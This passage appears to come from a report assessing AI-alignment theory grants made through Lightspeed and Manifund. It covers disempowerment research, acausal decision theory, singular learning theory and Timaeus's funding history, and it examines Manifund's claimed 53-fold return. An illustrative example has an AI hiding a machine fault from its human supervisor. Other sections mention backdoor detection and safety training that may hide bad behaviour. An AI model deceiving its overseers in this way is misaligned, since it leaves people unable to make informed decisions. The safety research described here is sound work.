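Searches have found no project that clearly matches "Jha Agent Foundations Research", which received $100,400. The Fox grant and the hackathon are too small to affect any judgement of the round much.

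### The announcement that never came

For five of the six theory grants, the purpose column in SFF's table reads "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". The entry for the sixth, Orthogonal, records only general support. Lightcone later said it might soon release a retrospective on the round, but neither the retrospective nor the announcement seems to have appeared by late 2026. Habryka answered questions in a public discussion, *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, without explaining why Lightspeed had chosen any particular theorist.

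One keen evaluator could be enough for Lightspeed to fund a project, so the missing reasons matter more than they would for a committee that voted. Orthogonal's $493,000 might reflect one person's enthusiasm or the agreement of all five evaluators, which would be quite different evidence about whether a shared round can judge theory. Outsiders also cannot tell whether any evaluator understood the mathematics, relied on references or knew the applicant personally. Lightspeed published nothing like Becker's disclosure about Long, although some of its theory grants were more than 30 times as large.

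The table also doesn't show what the theorists promised to do, how much they asked for, or how long the money was supposed to last. Publishing the applications might not have helped much, since Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* asked for only basic information in plain language. The rejected applications are missing too, so outsiders can't tell whether theorists succeeded more often than other applicants, or whether a better theory project was among the 500 or so that got nothing.

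The clearest public explanation for funding Orthogonal came from a donor who gave it $15,000 and commented under its launch post. The donor had first dismissed the group as too similar to MIRI and likely to reach the same dead end. After reading its more important posts, the donor was more confused and still thought it had "a pretty low chance of making a difference", but found its ideas unusual enough to be worth pursuing.

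## Which theory projects Manifund regrantors chose, and the reasons they wrote

Manifund's regrantors gave theorists much less money than Lightspeed did, but most of them published a reason. Leaving out Timaeus, Manifund's records and project pages include these grants for theory:

| Date | Project | Regrantor | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Paper on agency and disempowerment | Evan Hubinger | $60,000 |
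| 2023 | Introduction to singular learning theory | Adam Gleave | $10,530 |
| 2024 | PIBBSS | Ryan Kidd | $25,000 |
| 2024 | Two theorists' move to Montreal | Adam Gleave | $10,000 |
| May 2025 | Virtue-ethical rationality | Gavin Leech | $10,000 |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | Acausal research | Thomas Larsen ($40,000), Lauren Mangla ($30,000), Ryan Kidd ($10,000) | $80,000 |
| October 2025 | Groundless Alignment Residency | Richard Ngo | $15,000 |
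| November 2025 | Standalone world-models | Thomas Larsen | $40,000 |
| December 2025 | PIBBSS | Gavin Leech | $25,000 |

These grants total about $275,500, well under half of the $713,000 due to Orthogonal alone.

In 2023, the disempowerment paper and the singular learning theory project received about 4% of the roughly $1.9 million that regrantors gave. Including Timaeus raises the share to about 11%. The two 2024 grants were about 3% of the roughly $1.2 million that remains after subtracting 2023 and the 2025 programme from the total for all years. In the 2025 programme, which ran until June 2026, theory received $170,000 of about $2.0 million, or 8.5%.

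Most of the 2025 money went to mixed work or to organisations that support theorists. Only the world-models project is clearly theory proper, and it received 2% of the total, compared with 12% for theory proper at Lightspeed. The estimate leaves out Forethought, which received $365,000, more than any other project in that programme. Forethought's research is conceptual, but it is mostly about how society should handle superintelligent AI, not how to make an AI's goals safe. If it were counted as theory, the share would be about 27%.

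Nearly half of the 2025 theory money came from Thomas Larsen, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He spent $80,000 of his $100,000 on theory. On his profile, he had said he wanted to fund early-career people in AI governance and think tanks working on AI safety, so a donor could hardly have predicted the theory spending from his stated plans. If he had spent that $80,000 on governance, theory's share would have fallen to 4.5%.

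### Defining disempowerment

Damiano Fornasiere, a PhD student in mathematics, and Pietro Greiner, a master's student, asked for money to define what it means for one agent to take power from another. They hoped developers could use the definition to train AI systems that do not reduce people's agency. Manifund's page for the project, *Agency and (Dis)Empowerment*, includes two preliminary definitions, both using causal models, which represent how variables and decisions affect one another.

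A is the person and B is the AI. B's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and A's best response is the decision that gives A the highest utility under that policy.

- **Loss of decisional power:** B disempowers A if, under some other policy of B's, A could do better by making a different decision.
- **Need to cause outcomes:** B disempowers A if A has to spend effort controlling something, and could do something else at least as good if the outcome were guaranteed.

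Suppose Maya supervises a factory that an AI runs. The AI hides a fault from her, so her best decision is to leave the machines on, which is worth 5 to her. If the AI had told her, she could have switched them off and got 8, so she has lost decisional power. Now suppose the AI reports every fault but stops managing the temperature, and Maya spends her days adjusting the heating. She fully controls the temperature, but she would be free to do other work if it stayed right without her. The second definition covers this case.

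Taken literally, the first definition is too broad. It implies that a stranger who keeps his savings disempowers Maya, because with his money she could make different decisions and be better off. The definition needs a baseline for how B ought to treat A, and choosing one is partly an ethical question. Fornasiere and Greiner also warned that anyone who can measure disempowerment can train an AI to cause it.

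Hubinger suggested the application and paid the full amount. This included $30,000 to support both students for six months, $10,000 for trips to London and $20,000 for tax. His main reason was that experienced researchers, including Tom Everitt and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, would oversee the work. He believes "completely independent research is rarely a good idea for junior researchers", and commented on another Manifund grant that independent alignment work without a mentor had a poor track record. He was less sure about the theory. He was unsure what anyone would do with a mathematical definition of agency, though he thought it might help test how agentic AI models are.

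Fornasiere and Greiner later reported that they had stayed in London three times, reviewed the literature and compared several definitions. They were also preparing a submission to a major machine learning conference. The paper does not seem to have appeared. Fornasiere lists two AI research papers, neither about disempowerment.

Both then joined the Montreal safety team of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Gleave paid $10,000 towards the move and gave his reasons in Manifund's *Relocating to Montreal to work full time on AI safety*. He calculated that the money would buy six person-months of work alongside the team, which seemed cheap. But he doubted the research itself. He thought an earlier paper by the team was "theoretically neat" but avoided the hard parts of the safety problem.

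That paper is by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, and Fornasiere and Greiner are among its authors. It asks how a system could block dangerous actions without knowing which theory of the world is right. The system considers many theories and updates the probability of each as data arrive. To judge an action, it finds the theory τ with the highest value of

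P(τ | D) × P(harm | action, τ, D)

where D is the data so far. It then uses that theory's estimate of harm as a cautious upper limit.

For example, suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and estimate the chance of harm at 1%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying each probability by its estimate gives 0.006, 0.15 and 0.09. The second product is the largest, so the system uses that theory's estimate, 50%, as its upper limit on the chance of harm. An average weighted by probability would be about 25%, which is too low if the second theory is true. If the third theory is true, 50% is also too low at first, but new data should make that theory more probable. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough independent observations from the same source, the true chance of harm will not exceed the limit. The proof requires the true theory to be among those the system considers, and it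 does not establish how many observations are enough.

Gleave objected that work like this pushes the difficulty into the safety specification, which determines what counts as harm. That seems fair, since the paper leaves producing information about harm to future work. His criticism of a theory he was funding is the clearest case among these grants of a regrantor arguing from a theory's content.

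Fornasiere is now a senior research scientist at LawZero, an AI safety institute founded by Bengio, where he has worked on the mathematical foundations of "Scientist AI", Bengio's proposal for an AI that is safe because it has no desires. So Hubinger's $60,000 seems to have helped the students' careers more than the theory of disempowerment, although they might have gone to Montreal without it.

### Cooperation without contact

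The largest theory project of the 2025 programme concerns how AI systems should make decisions when other agents reason the same way. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects, while one that follows evidential decision theory also considers what choosing it reveals about things the action cannot affect.

Suppose two copies of an AI play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A causal decision theorist betrays, because betrayal pays more whatever the other copy does. But suppose the copies make the same choice 90% of the time. An evidential decision theorist then expects:

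- 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 from cooperating
- 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from betraying

It therefore cooperates, and its copy probably does too, although neither influences the other. Philosophers call this kind of cooperation acausal. With these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only if the copies make the same choice more than about 71% of the time.

Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen described their plans on Manifund in *Acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*. They think future AI systems may face choices involving other agents on a vast scale, including civilisations they can never contact, and that poor decisions could make humanity lose all its resources. In a more ordinary version of the problem, a chatbot does no harm by recommending a quiet road to one driver, but if every copy recommends it, the road fills up. The team wanted models to consider what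 happens when all their copies give the same advice.

They considered the work urgent because an AI might keep a bad decision theory as it became more intelligent. An agent that follows causal decision theory and can shape its successors will want them to reason similarly. Most training that involves several AI agents also rewards causal reasoning, so a company could instil it without noticing. The argument for starting early is plausible, but it depends on an AI's early habits surviving a lot of later training and reflection.

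The team planned to train language models to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against themselves and then check whether the models' stated opinions about decision theory had changed. The Manifund money was mainly for Cooper's salary.

Larsen thought the team had some of "the clearest thoughts in the world" on the subject, and several people he trusted had given the team good references. He also thought the team might well make no progress, and that any progress might do harm. One such danger was that AI systems might learn or reveal harmful information about acausal interactions, and the team considered working on how to prevent this. Larsen added $10,000 in January 2026 because fewer people had donated than he expected.

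Kidd and Mangla, who is now Larsen's colleague, together gave half of the $80,000. Neither seems to have published a reason, although explaining grants was supposed to be one of Manifund's strengths.

By early 2026 the team had moved towards the broader problem of how well language models reason about questions with no answer key, such as those in philosophy. It had built a dataset to measure this and was trying to build a model that could write good critiques of arguments. It had also drafted 10 to 15 posts introducing acausal research to newcomers. The dataset, the grant's main early product, could help theorists, but it is a tool for experiments on language models rather than a piece of decision theory.

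The team had not yet used the money when it reported this progress, but Nguyen said that having it secured had already helped with budgeting and with planning to bring everyone to the San Francisco Bay Area. Nguyen withdrew $80,050 around June 2026, about a year after the first grants.

### Concepts that any mind would use

Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, wants to build a model of the world that has no goals of its own and that people can read. The project relies on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that all efficient minds come to divide the world into roughly the same concepts. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but anyone predicting how it will push on its container can ignore most of their details and measure pressure and temperature. People, aliens and AI systems should all find those two quantities useful.

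If the hypothesis is true, researchers might be able to define mathematically what makes a good concept and write a program to find such concepts in data. They could then look for the same concepts inside an AI and delete dangerous knowledge or limit what the AI can think about. If AI systems instead use concepts that people cannot recognise, a readable model may be impossible or may leave out something important.

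In an earlier proposal on Manifund, Ruthenis looked for the origin of these concepts in physics. Quantum mechanics can describe a particle as if it took every possible path, with some paths reinforcing one another and others cancelling out. Ruthenis suspected that histories in which the world splits into loosely connected parts reinforce one another more, which would make us more likely to observe them. Ruthenis had not yet expressed this idea mathematically and promised to try something else if it failed. Ruthenis also argued that several independent approaches are useful in a field without quick experiments, because researchers can be more confident in a result when several approaches lead to it.

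That proposal asked for between $22,500 and $180,000, at $7,500 a month. At that rate, Larsen's $40,000 would last just over five months. He gave it because few people were thinking seriously about how to solve alignment, and Ruthenis's posts had impressed him. His "median case view is that this doesn't end up mattering", since the agenda was very hard and unlikely to work. But the work was cheap and neglected, and would matter a great deal if it succeeded. He also hoped the money would help Ruthenis move to the United States and work with others in person.

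At a 1 in 500 chance of success, the $40,000 grant is worthwhile if success is worth more than $20 million, but at 1 in 50,000, success has to be worth more than $2 billion. Larsen gave no estimate, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose between these two probabilities by reading the agenda, so most of the argument depends on whether Ruthenis is the right person to try.

Smaller donors reasoned similarly. One Manifund donor liked the idea of a readable model without goals, but was not very confident in that judgement and was somewhat sceptical of theory. Another had decided to give before Ruthenis wrote up the agenda, and had not taken the time to understand it fully.

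In late 2023, Ruthenis hoped to have a robust solution to alignment by 2030 and solid intermediate results by the end of 2025. In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis (2025) was satisfied with progress and had a high-level plan. That September, Ruthenis published posts on the agenda's subproblems and offered $5 to $100 to readers who found holes in it or gave useful information. All of this came before Larsen's grant, which does not seem to have led to a published result yet. Paying critics is a sensible way to test a theory that few people would read unpaid, but $100 buys little of an expert's time.

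### Smaller grants for theory

In *Introductory resources for Singular Learning Theory*, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts asked for six weeks' salary to write a literature review. Gleave had supervised him during an internship and thought a good introduction would save newcomers time. Gleave was unsure about the theory, writing that "grandiose theories pop up now and again" and rarely work out. He also wondered why a theory several decades old had become popular only recently. Still, he thought the field needed a replacement for the usual theory of machine learning, because experiments on deep networks contradicted its predictions. He thought understanding networks would help engineers build systems with strong guarantees, while trial and error might be enough for systems that only work most of the time.

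Farrugia-Roberts didn't finish the review and judged that the project had failed. During the six weeks, though, he replicated an experiment on how language models learn from examples in their prompts, and that work became the foundation for a joint paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. He also taught other researchers to run experiments on free Google hardware. In 2026, he reported that he was leading the development of introductory material on the theory with a group called Iliad, so the original idea may still produce something. His report is useful to other funders because it shows what the $10,530 paid for and what was left undone.

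In *Virtue ethical rationality and training dynamics*, Peli Grietzer proposed giving an AI goals such as promoting honesty honestly, as someone might promote peace peacefully. An ordinary planner with the goal of honesty might lie if one lie would make many other people more honest. Grietzer thought his approach would make it easier to train an AI to value transparency, and possibly to accept correction. The idea is attractive, but developers would still need to define what counts as acting honestly, and a rule that looks clear in one situation may be unclear in another.

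Leech had worked with Grietzer on two machine learning papers and knew he was good at experiments. The proposal was so untechnical that Leech wrote, "If I didn't know the above, the doc would worry me." This is perhaps the best example in this section of a regrantor using knowledge that other funders lacked. Leech also said that Grietzer had struggled to find collaborators, and Grietzer publicly corrected him by naming two decision theory advisers. The project was supposed to take three or four months from May 2025. By 2026 Grietzer had refined the theory with critics' help, and experiments with Joel Lehman were in progress.

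PIBBSS helps experienced academics from other fields apply their skills to AI safety. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, gave it the minimum it had asked for in 2024 so that other donors would have time to consider it. He thought it mainly supported basic research, some of which was unlikely to succeed but might be critical if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected. He did not know how to evaluate such research and preferred to rely on PIBBSS. The donor who had delegated to Kidd was therefore, in effect, relying on PIBBSS's staff.

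He trusted them partly because of Adam Shai's mathematical approach to interpretability, which Lightspeed had probably also funded, and Martín Soto's work on decision theory. Kidd worried that PIBBSS was moving towards mainstream interpretability and urged it to "embrace the weird". He admitted that his grant made little difference to an organisation with such a large budget.

The Groundless Alignment Residency only loosely counts as theory. Prasad, in *Groundless Alignment Residency 2025*, asked for $30,000 to bring several fellows together for three or four weeks, probably in India. The fellows were building software based on a theoretical agenda, including a tool that maps the tangents in a live conversation. Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, paid half. His only public explanation was "I'm very excited about the groundless agenda."

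### What persuaded the regrantors

| Grant | People | Idea | Neglected by others | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment (Hubinger) | Experienced mentors | Unsure of its use | – | – |
| Singular learning theory (Gleave) | Former intern | Plausible but unproven | – | Yes |
| Move to Montreal (Gleave) | Relevant experience | Sceptical | – | Yes |
| PIBBSS in 2024 (Kidd) | Knew some of its leaders | Left to PIBBSS | Yes | – |
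| Virtue-ethical rationality (Leech) | Had worked with Grietzer | Intriguing | Yes | Yes |
| Acausal research (Larsen) | Trusted references | Might do harm | Yes | – |
| World-models (Larsen) | Impressive posts | Probably won't work | Yes | Yes |
| Groundless residency (Ngo) | – | Excited | – | – |

Trust in people mattered most to the regrantors. They cited it in seven of the eight explanations, and in most of them it outweighed doubts about the idea. Habryka had similarly relied on references when the LTFF funded Kosoy. None of the regrantors went through a proof or defended a particular definition. Gleave came closest to assessing the theories themselves, and both times he mainly explained his doubts.

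This weakens Manifund's argument that regrantors can judge work that a central funder cannot. Leech and Gleave knew things about their grantees that an outsider would have struggled to learn. But anyone could have read Ruthenis's posts, and a large funder could have asked for references on the acausal team. In those cases, Larsen seems to have differed from other funders mostly in being willing to fund work that would probably fail.

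Trusting people is still a reasonable way to choose a $10,000 project, since a full technical review could cost a large part of the grant. It works less well for deciding whether to continue funding, because a careful and talented theorist can spend years on a mistaken definition while friends keep giving them good references.

The regrantors also disagreed about what kind of person to trust. Hubinger wanted junior researchers to have a mentor, while Larsen backed Ruthenis, who worked independently but had several years' experience and had won prizes for alignment research. Regranting let each follow his own rule. Neither the mentored disempowerment project nor Farrugia-Roberts's shorter project has produced its promised paper, so these few grants give little support to either rule.

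Regrantors cited neglect more often over time. Neither Hubinger nor Gleave mentioned it when they explained their 2023 grants, but Kidd, Leech and Larsen all did later. Leech guessed in 2025 that funders had turned Grietzer down partly because "theory is de-emphasised now". In a 2026 comment on Manifund, he listed "the return of theory" among the year's developments in AI safety. If he is right, neglect may soon be a weaker reason for funding theory.

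### Proposals that regrantors passed over

In April 2025, Manifund listed a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for a mathematical theory of agents with limited computing power. None of the 146 grants in the 2025 programme went to it. Kosoy had a longer record in alignment theory than most of the grant recipients, and the proposal was much closer to agent foundations than most of the funded projects.

It is unclear whether any regrantor read the proposal and rejected it. Some may have thought Kosoy could raise money elsewhere, since the LTFF and Lightspeed had already supported the research. Others may have wanted to split a $100,000 budget among several small projects. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* had described the programme as a source of $5,000 to $50,000 grants for early-stage work, and Kosoy's research programme was well past that stage.

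Within weeks of the regranting launch in 2023, Alexander Bistagne's *Alignment is Hard* had raised about $6,000 from independent donors and nothing from regrantors. One donor hoped it would help persuade people that the most advanced AI models are fundamentally uncontrollable, and so lead to a worldwide halt in their development.

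## Timaeus: what an early grant led to

Regrantors were much keener on a proposal that Jesse Hoogland posted through Manifund's open call in summer 2023. He wanted six months to find out whether singular learning theory could help researchers understand how structure forms inside a neural network. Four regrantors gave $143,200. The project grew into Timaeus, a research group. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, an alignment organisation with a $160 million grant. Manifund now argues that this first grant was worth more than all the money its regrantors have given away.

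### How much room a solution has

In the toy network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, the pairs with ab = 6 form a curve on a graph of a against b, and the network can move along this curve without changing its output. Real networks have many more freedoms like this. For example, if the connection leading out of a neuron has strength zero, the connections into it can take any values without affecting the output. In Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, Hoogland and the mathematician Daniel Murfet describe a jagged landscape full of "singularities", where a model can change internally without behaving differently.

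Many standard results in statistics assume that each parameter setting gives different behaviour, and that the loss (a measure of the model's error) rises in every direction from the best setting, like the sides of a bowl. Singular learning theory also covers models that break these assumptions.

Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the best occupy a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ, so λ measures how quickly that volume shrinks as ε decreases.

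Suppose a model with two parameters has a bowl-shaped loss, a² + b². The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. In the toy network, the loss is (ab − 6)², and these settings form a thin strip along the curve ab = 6. The strip's width shrinks with the square root of ε, so λ = ½. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the disc loses 99% of its area and the strip loses only 90%.

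A model with d parameters and no redundancy has λ = d/2, and redundancy makes λ smaller. So 2λ is something like the number of parameters a solution really uses, which is why researchers treat λ as a measure of complexity.

### Why learning might jump

The theory predicts which solution an ideal Bayesian learner will prefer. Such a learner starts with many possible parameter settings and shifts its belief towards those that predict the data well. The argument, leaving out some smaller terms, goes like this:

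1. After n examples, a setting with average loss L has a weight proportional to e^(−nL).
2. Around a solution, settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the best have lost most of their weight. The room that still counts is therefore the volume for ε = 1/n, which is roughly (1/n)^λ.
3. Multiplying the two gives the total weight of the solution and its surroundings, e^(−nL) × n^(−λ).
4. The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy, F ≈ nL + λ log n. The learner favours the solution with the lowest F.

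The error penalty, nL, grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the complexity penalty, λ log n, grows much more slowly. A simple solution can therefore score better than a more accurate one when there is little data, but the more accurate one scores better once there is enough.

Suppose a crude solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 10, while a more refined one has L = 0.10 and λ = 50:

| Examples | F, crude | F, refined | Odds |
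|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,461 | Overwhelmingly for crude |
| 40,000 | 4,506 | 4,530 | About 23 billion to 1 for crude |
| 45,000 | 5,057 | 5,036 | About 2 billion to 1 for refined |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,576 | Overwhelmingly for refined |

The two solutions are equally probable at about 42,600 examples. The learner assigns almost all the probability to the crude solution shortly before that point and to the refined one shortly after it. Researchers call this switch a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

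Developmental interpretability applies this idea to training. If a network acquires new abilities or habits in such jumps, researchers could watch for the jumps and study each new structure as it appears, without taking apart the finished network. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* describes the hope that this would help developers predict dangerous capabilities and intervene early.

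The argument has a large gap, though, because developers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference. Gradient descent keeps a single parameter setting and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss. A network trained this way can get stuck near a solution that the formula disfavours, and the number of training steps is not the same as n. So in 2023 the formula was a reason to look for jumps in real training, but researchers still had to check whether they occurred.

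### What Hoogland's team promised

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al.) set out a longer research plan in July 2023, and the Manifund proposal covered its first phase. The core team was Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Stan van Wingerden and Murfet, whose group is at the University of Melbourne. They had just run a summit on singular learning theory and alignment, with about 40 people attending in person and 140 online.

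According to the proposal on Manifund, the team would:

- finish analysing transitions in a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to store more features than it has neurons
- do the same for induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns (if "Maya Okafor" appeared earlier in a text, they help predict "Okafor" after the next "Maya")
- look for transitions in other networks whose internal circuits researchers already understood, using λ and several other measures
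- sort the weights at each transition into control variables, which drive the change, and state variables, which jump (for freezing water, temperature is a control variable)
- compare the structures that appeared at the transitions with those in the finished network
- assess confidentially whether the work could help people build more powerful AI

This was much more testable than most theory proposals. An outsider could read the papers six months later and see whether the transitions were there. But the team expected to "confirm" that the programme was viable, and did not say what result would make it give up. It also expected concrete new techniques for alignment within two years.

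### Four regrantors and their reasons

Evan Hubinger, Hoogland's former mentor at MATS, was the main funder, as Richardson notes. Manifund's Rachel Weinberg was excited about the proposal and wanted other regrantors to act. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* reports that she considered a dominance assurance contract, in which backers get their money back with a bonus if a project misses its funding target. She instead made a simpler offer, to add 10% to what another regrantor gave, and Hubinger accepted. Together they gave $113,200, so his share was probably a little over $100,000 and hers about $10,000.

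Ryan Kidd gave $20,000, two-fifths of his starting budget, in the first regrant on his Manifund profile. As co-director of MATS, he may have known Hoogland's work. The project also fits what Kidd has said he wants to fund, including exploratory research that connects theory with machine learning experiments. He thinks people who can make that connection are rare and hard to train.

The remaining $10,000 came from Marcus Abramovitch, who ran a cryptocurrency fund. He was an unlikely backer of theory, since his profile says that people solve problems by working on them directly rather than by "armchair philosophizing". Abramovitch liked having several approaches to interpretability, thought the researchers were cheap for their quality, and hoped the grant would bring Murfet into the field. He also thought Hoogland was a good communicator and van Wingerden was very smart. If the theory had merit,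 he expected much knowledge from physics and chemistry to carry over to it.

Abramovitch wrote that he was "not equipped to judge" whether it did have merit. He was also unsure whether the team had thought about what to do if it succeeded. He disclosed that he might hire van Wingerden as a consultant, although he thought the grant would make that harder.

Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth also endorsed the research agenda. Their support is probably better evidence about the mathematics than Abramovitch's, because both are alignment theorists. But unlike a regrantor, neither had to choose between this project and others that needed the same money.

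### What the experiments found

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by slightly changing a trained network's weights and measuring how the loss responds. They call this estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC). *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a second Manifund proposal from 2024, summarised what Timaeus and its collaborators had found using the LLC.

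The researchers used the LLC to detect phase transitions in the toy model of superposition and in deep linear networks, both of which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. Larger networks went through recognisable stages, but without the same sharp jumps. In some stages the LLC fell substantially while the loss barely moved, so the network was becoming simpler, but the loss alone would hardly have shown this.

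This finding is useful, but weaker than the original idea of sudden transitions. Richardson wrote in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that later work seemed to have validated the existence and significance of phase transitions. That is accurate for the small models, but the evidence in larger ones is for gradual stages.

Wang and colleagues then made the measurement more specific by disturbing only some of the weights, or by measuring the loss on only one kind of text. In a 3-million-parameter language model, the attention heads (components that let the model use earlier words) became more distinct from one another during training, and the LLC tracked the change. Some induction heads had partly specialised in computer code. For every head, the LLC measured on a particular kind of data rose and then fell. Hoogland told Daniel Filan in an interview that the tool had also led to the discovery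 of a previously unknown component, the "multigram circuit" (Filan (2024), in *38.2*).

Carroll, Hoogland and Murfet tested the trade-off between error and complexity more directly. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next value in a numerical relationship after seeing several examples of it in a prompt. The network could use ridge regression, a general method that works passably for any such relationship, or a more complex method that was tailored to the relationships in its training data and made smaller errors. During training, networks can start close to ridge regression and then move away from it, which the free-energy formula explains as giving up simplicity for accuracy. This matches the pattern in the table above, and it is the closest match between the formula and real training in this group of results. Lightspeed's grant for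 "Carroll Developmental Interpretability" probably supported the same Liam Carroll, who was an independent researcher before he joined Timaeus.

Timaeus also scaled up its measurements. By mid-2024 it had extensive experience with models of a few million parameters and some with models of a few hundred million. By the end of that year it could estimate the LLC for models with billions of parameters.

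In his closing update on Manifund, Hoogland called the 2023 project "a major success". The team had completed the superposition and induction-head analyses and part of the planned comparison with known structures, but had not yet sorted weights into state and control variables. He thought the next priority was to "make direct contact with alignment", because understanding networks was not enough.

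### From understanding to safety

That next step has gone more slowly. The 2024 proposal asked for $670,000 over eight months to apply the theory to four safety problems. Timaeus received $80,680 for it, about 12% of the total. Hoogland closed the project in August 2026 with an unusually frank account:

| Planned in 2024 | Outcome by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| A safety test based on a model's inner workings | Unpublished, but some ideas went into a paper on compressibility and complexity |
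| Detecting backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off | Timaeus built no detector, but other researchers succeeded with a closely related method |
| Explaining why safety training may hide bad behaviour | A position paper, and further work on biases in the models that score answers during training |
| Studying attacks that fill a prompt with bad examples | Not attempted, though a 2026 paper covers related questions |

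Timaeus completed none of the four projects as described. It had received only a fraction of the money it asked for and changed its priorities as the research went on, so this isn't simply a failure. The backdoor result is encouraging because people outside the project produced it. Still, the team had hoped in 2023 to have new alignment techniques by about mid-2025, and by then it mostly had better measurements.

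Adam Gleave, who had funded an introduction to singular learning theory in 2023, also gave to the 2024 project. He was impressed by how quickly Timaeus had built a strong team, and credited it with making the study of networks during training more popular. He did not understand the theory well enough to judge it. He had seen other elegant approximations, such as the neural tangent kernel, turn out to explain less than people hoped, and this made him want more evidence. If the theory was a dead end, he expected Timaeus to notice and do something else. (He disclosed that he advised the group informally and that Hoogland worked from his organisation's offices.)

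His bet on the team has probably held up better than any bet on phase transitions would have. When the larger models showed stages instead of jumps, the researchers changed their account and kept using the tool that worked. Shallow Review estimates that 10 to 50 people now work full-time on this broad area, which includes research outside Timaeus.

### Following the money

| Date | Source | Amount |
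|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| Late 2023 | SFF's own round | $426,000 |
| Late 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $29,400 |
| From 2024 | Manifund donors, for the second proposal | $80,680 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, two grants | about $3.5 million |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $160 million |

When Timaeus announced its launch in October 2023, it named Manifund as the source of its funding and said it could use another $500,000. It got most of that from the late 2023 rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $426,000 of Tallinn's money in its own round and listed a separate $29,400 through Lightspeed. Manifund describes a single SFF grant of $455,000, almost exactly the sum of the two. SFF also provided $20,000 for the organisers of the summit on singular learning theory through a speculation grant. After hearing of SFF's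 support for the team, Abramovitch decided not to give more for the time being.

Between October 2023 and mid-2024, Timaeus raised about $800,000, including money from the LTFF and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. By then it had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff and enough money to last until January 2025. According to Manifund (2026), Coefficient Giving gave it grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025, and in June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution.

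Resolution, previously called Sequent, wants to make alignment research rigorous and fast, with AI systems doing part of the theoretical work. It will receive $108 million of its grant as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The base includes a small budget for regranting, so some of the money may go to outside researchers, much as Manifund's went to Hoogland.

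Neither Resolution's announcement nor Coefficient Giving's description of the grant mentions Timaeus, so it is hard to say how much credit Timaeus deserves for the $160 million.

### Was it a 53-fold return?

Manifund has tried to say. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it had been a start-up and the regrantors its investors. The calculation has four steps:

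1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, of which the regrantors gave about 24%.
2. Roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK AI Security Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, may deserve much of the credit, so Manifund gives Timaeus 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million.
3. $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' $143,200 would therefore have grown to about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund puts at its entire regranting budget to date.

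Manifund explicitly assumes that all donations in a year make up one funding round and that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself in each round.

The second assumption causes trouble because Manifund left out dilution. Suppose the share is 20%. Selling 20% for $599,700 values Timaeus at about $3 million, and the regrantors own 4.8% of it. By 2026, selling 20% for $32 million values the Timaeus part of Resolution at $160 million, and 4.8% of that is indeed $7.6 million. But every time a start-up sells a new 20%, its earlier investors keep only 80% of the stake they had. After rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the regrantors would own about 2.4%, worth $3.9 million.

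The result also depends heavily on how much of the grant one credits to Timaeus:

| Version of the calculation | Value of the regrantors' stake |
|---|---|
| Half of the $160 million credited to Timaeus | $19.1 million |
| Manifund's version, with 20% credited | $7.6 million |
| 20%, counting only the $108 million base | just under $5.2 million |
| 20%, with three later rounds of 20% each | $3.9 million |
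| 5% credited | $1.9 million |
| 5%, with three later rounds of 20% each | $1.0 million |

Without dilution, the stake pays for the whole regranting programme only if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the grant. Even if it deserves 20%, the stake falls short if each later round sells more than about 12%. Manifund calls its 20% figure conservative, which may be right given the make-up of the founding team. But nobody has a good way to choose between 5% and 20%, and the conclusion depends on that choice.

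Using Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants avoids this guess, because they went directly to Timaeus. The grants totaled $3.5 million, nearly six times what Timaeus raised in 2023, which would make the regrantors' stake worth about $840,000 before any dilution. That would be an excellent return for an investor, but it is about a sixth of the amount needed to support Manifund's claim.

### What a later grant can measure

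A deeper problem is that the $160 million is the cost of research that Resolution mostly hasn't done yet. If two teams could solve the same problem but one needed ten times as much money, Manifund's method would give that team ten times the value. A start-up's price at least reflects what investors expect to earn, and they lose their own money if they are wrong, whereas a foundation that pays too much for alignment theory may never find out.

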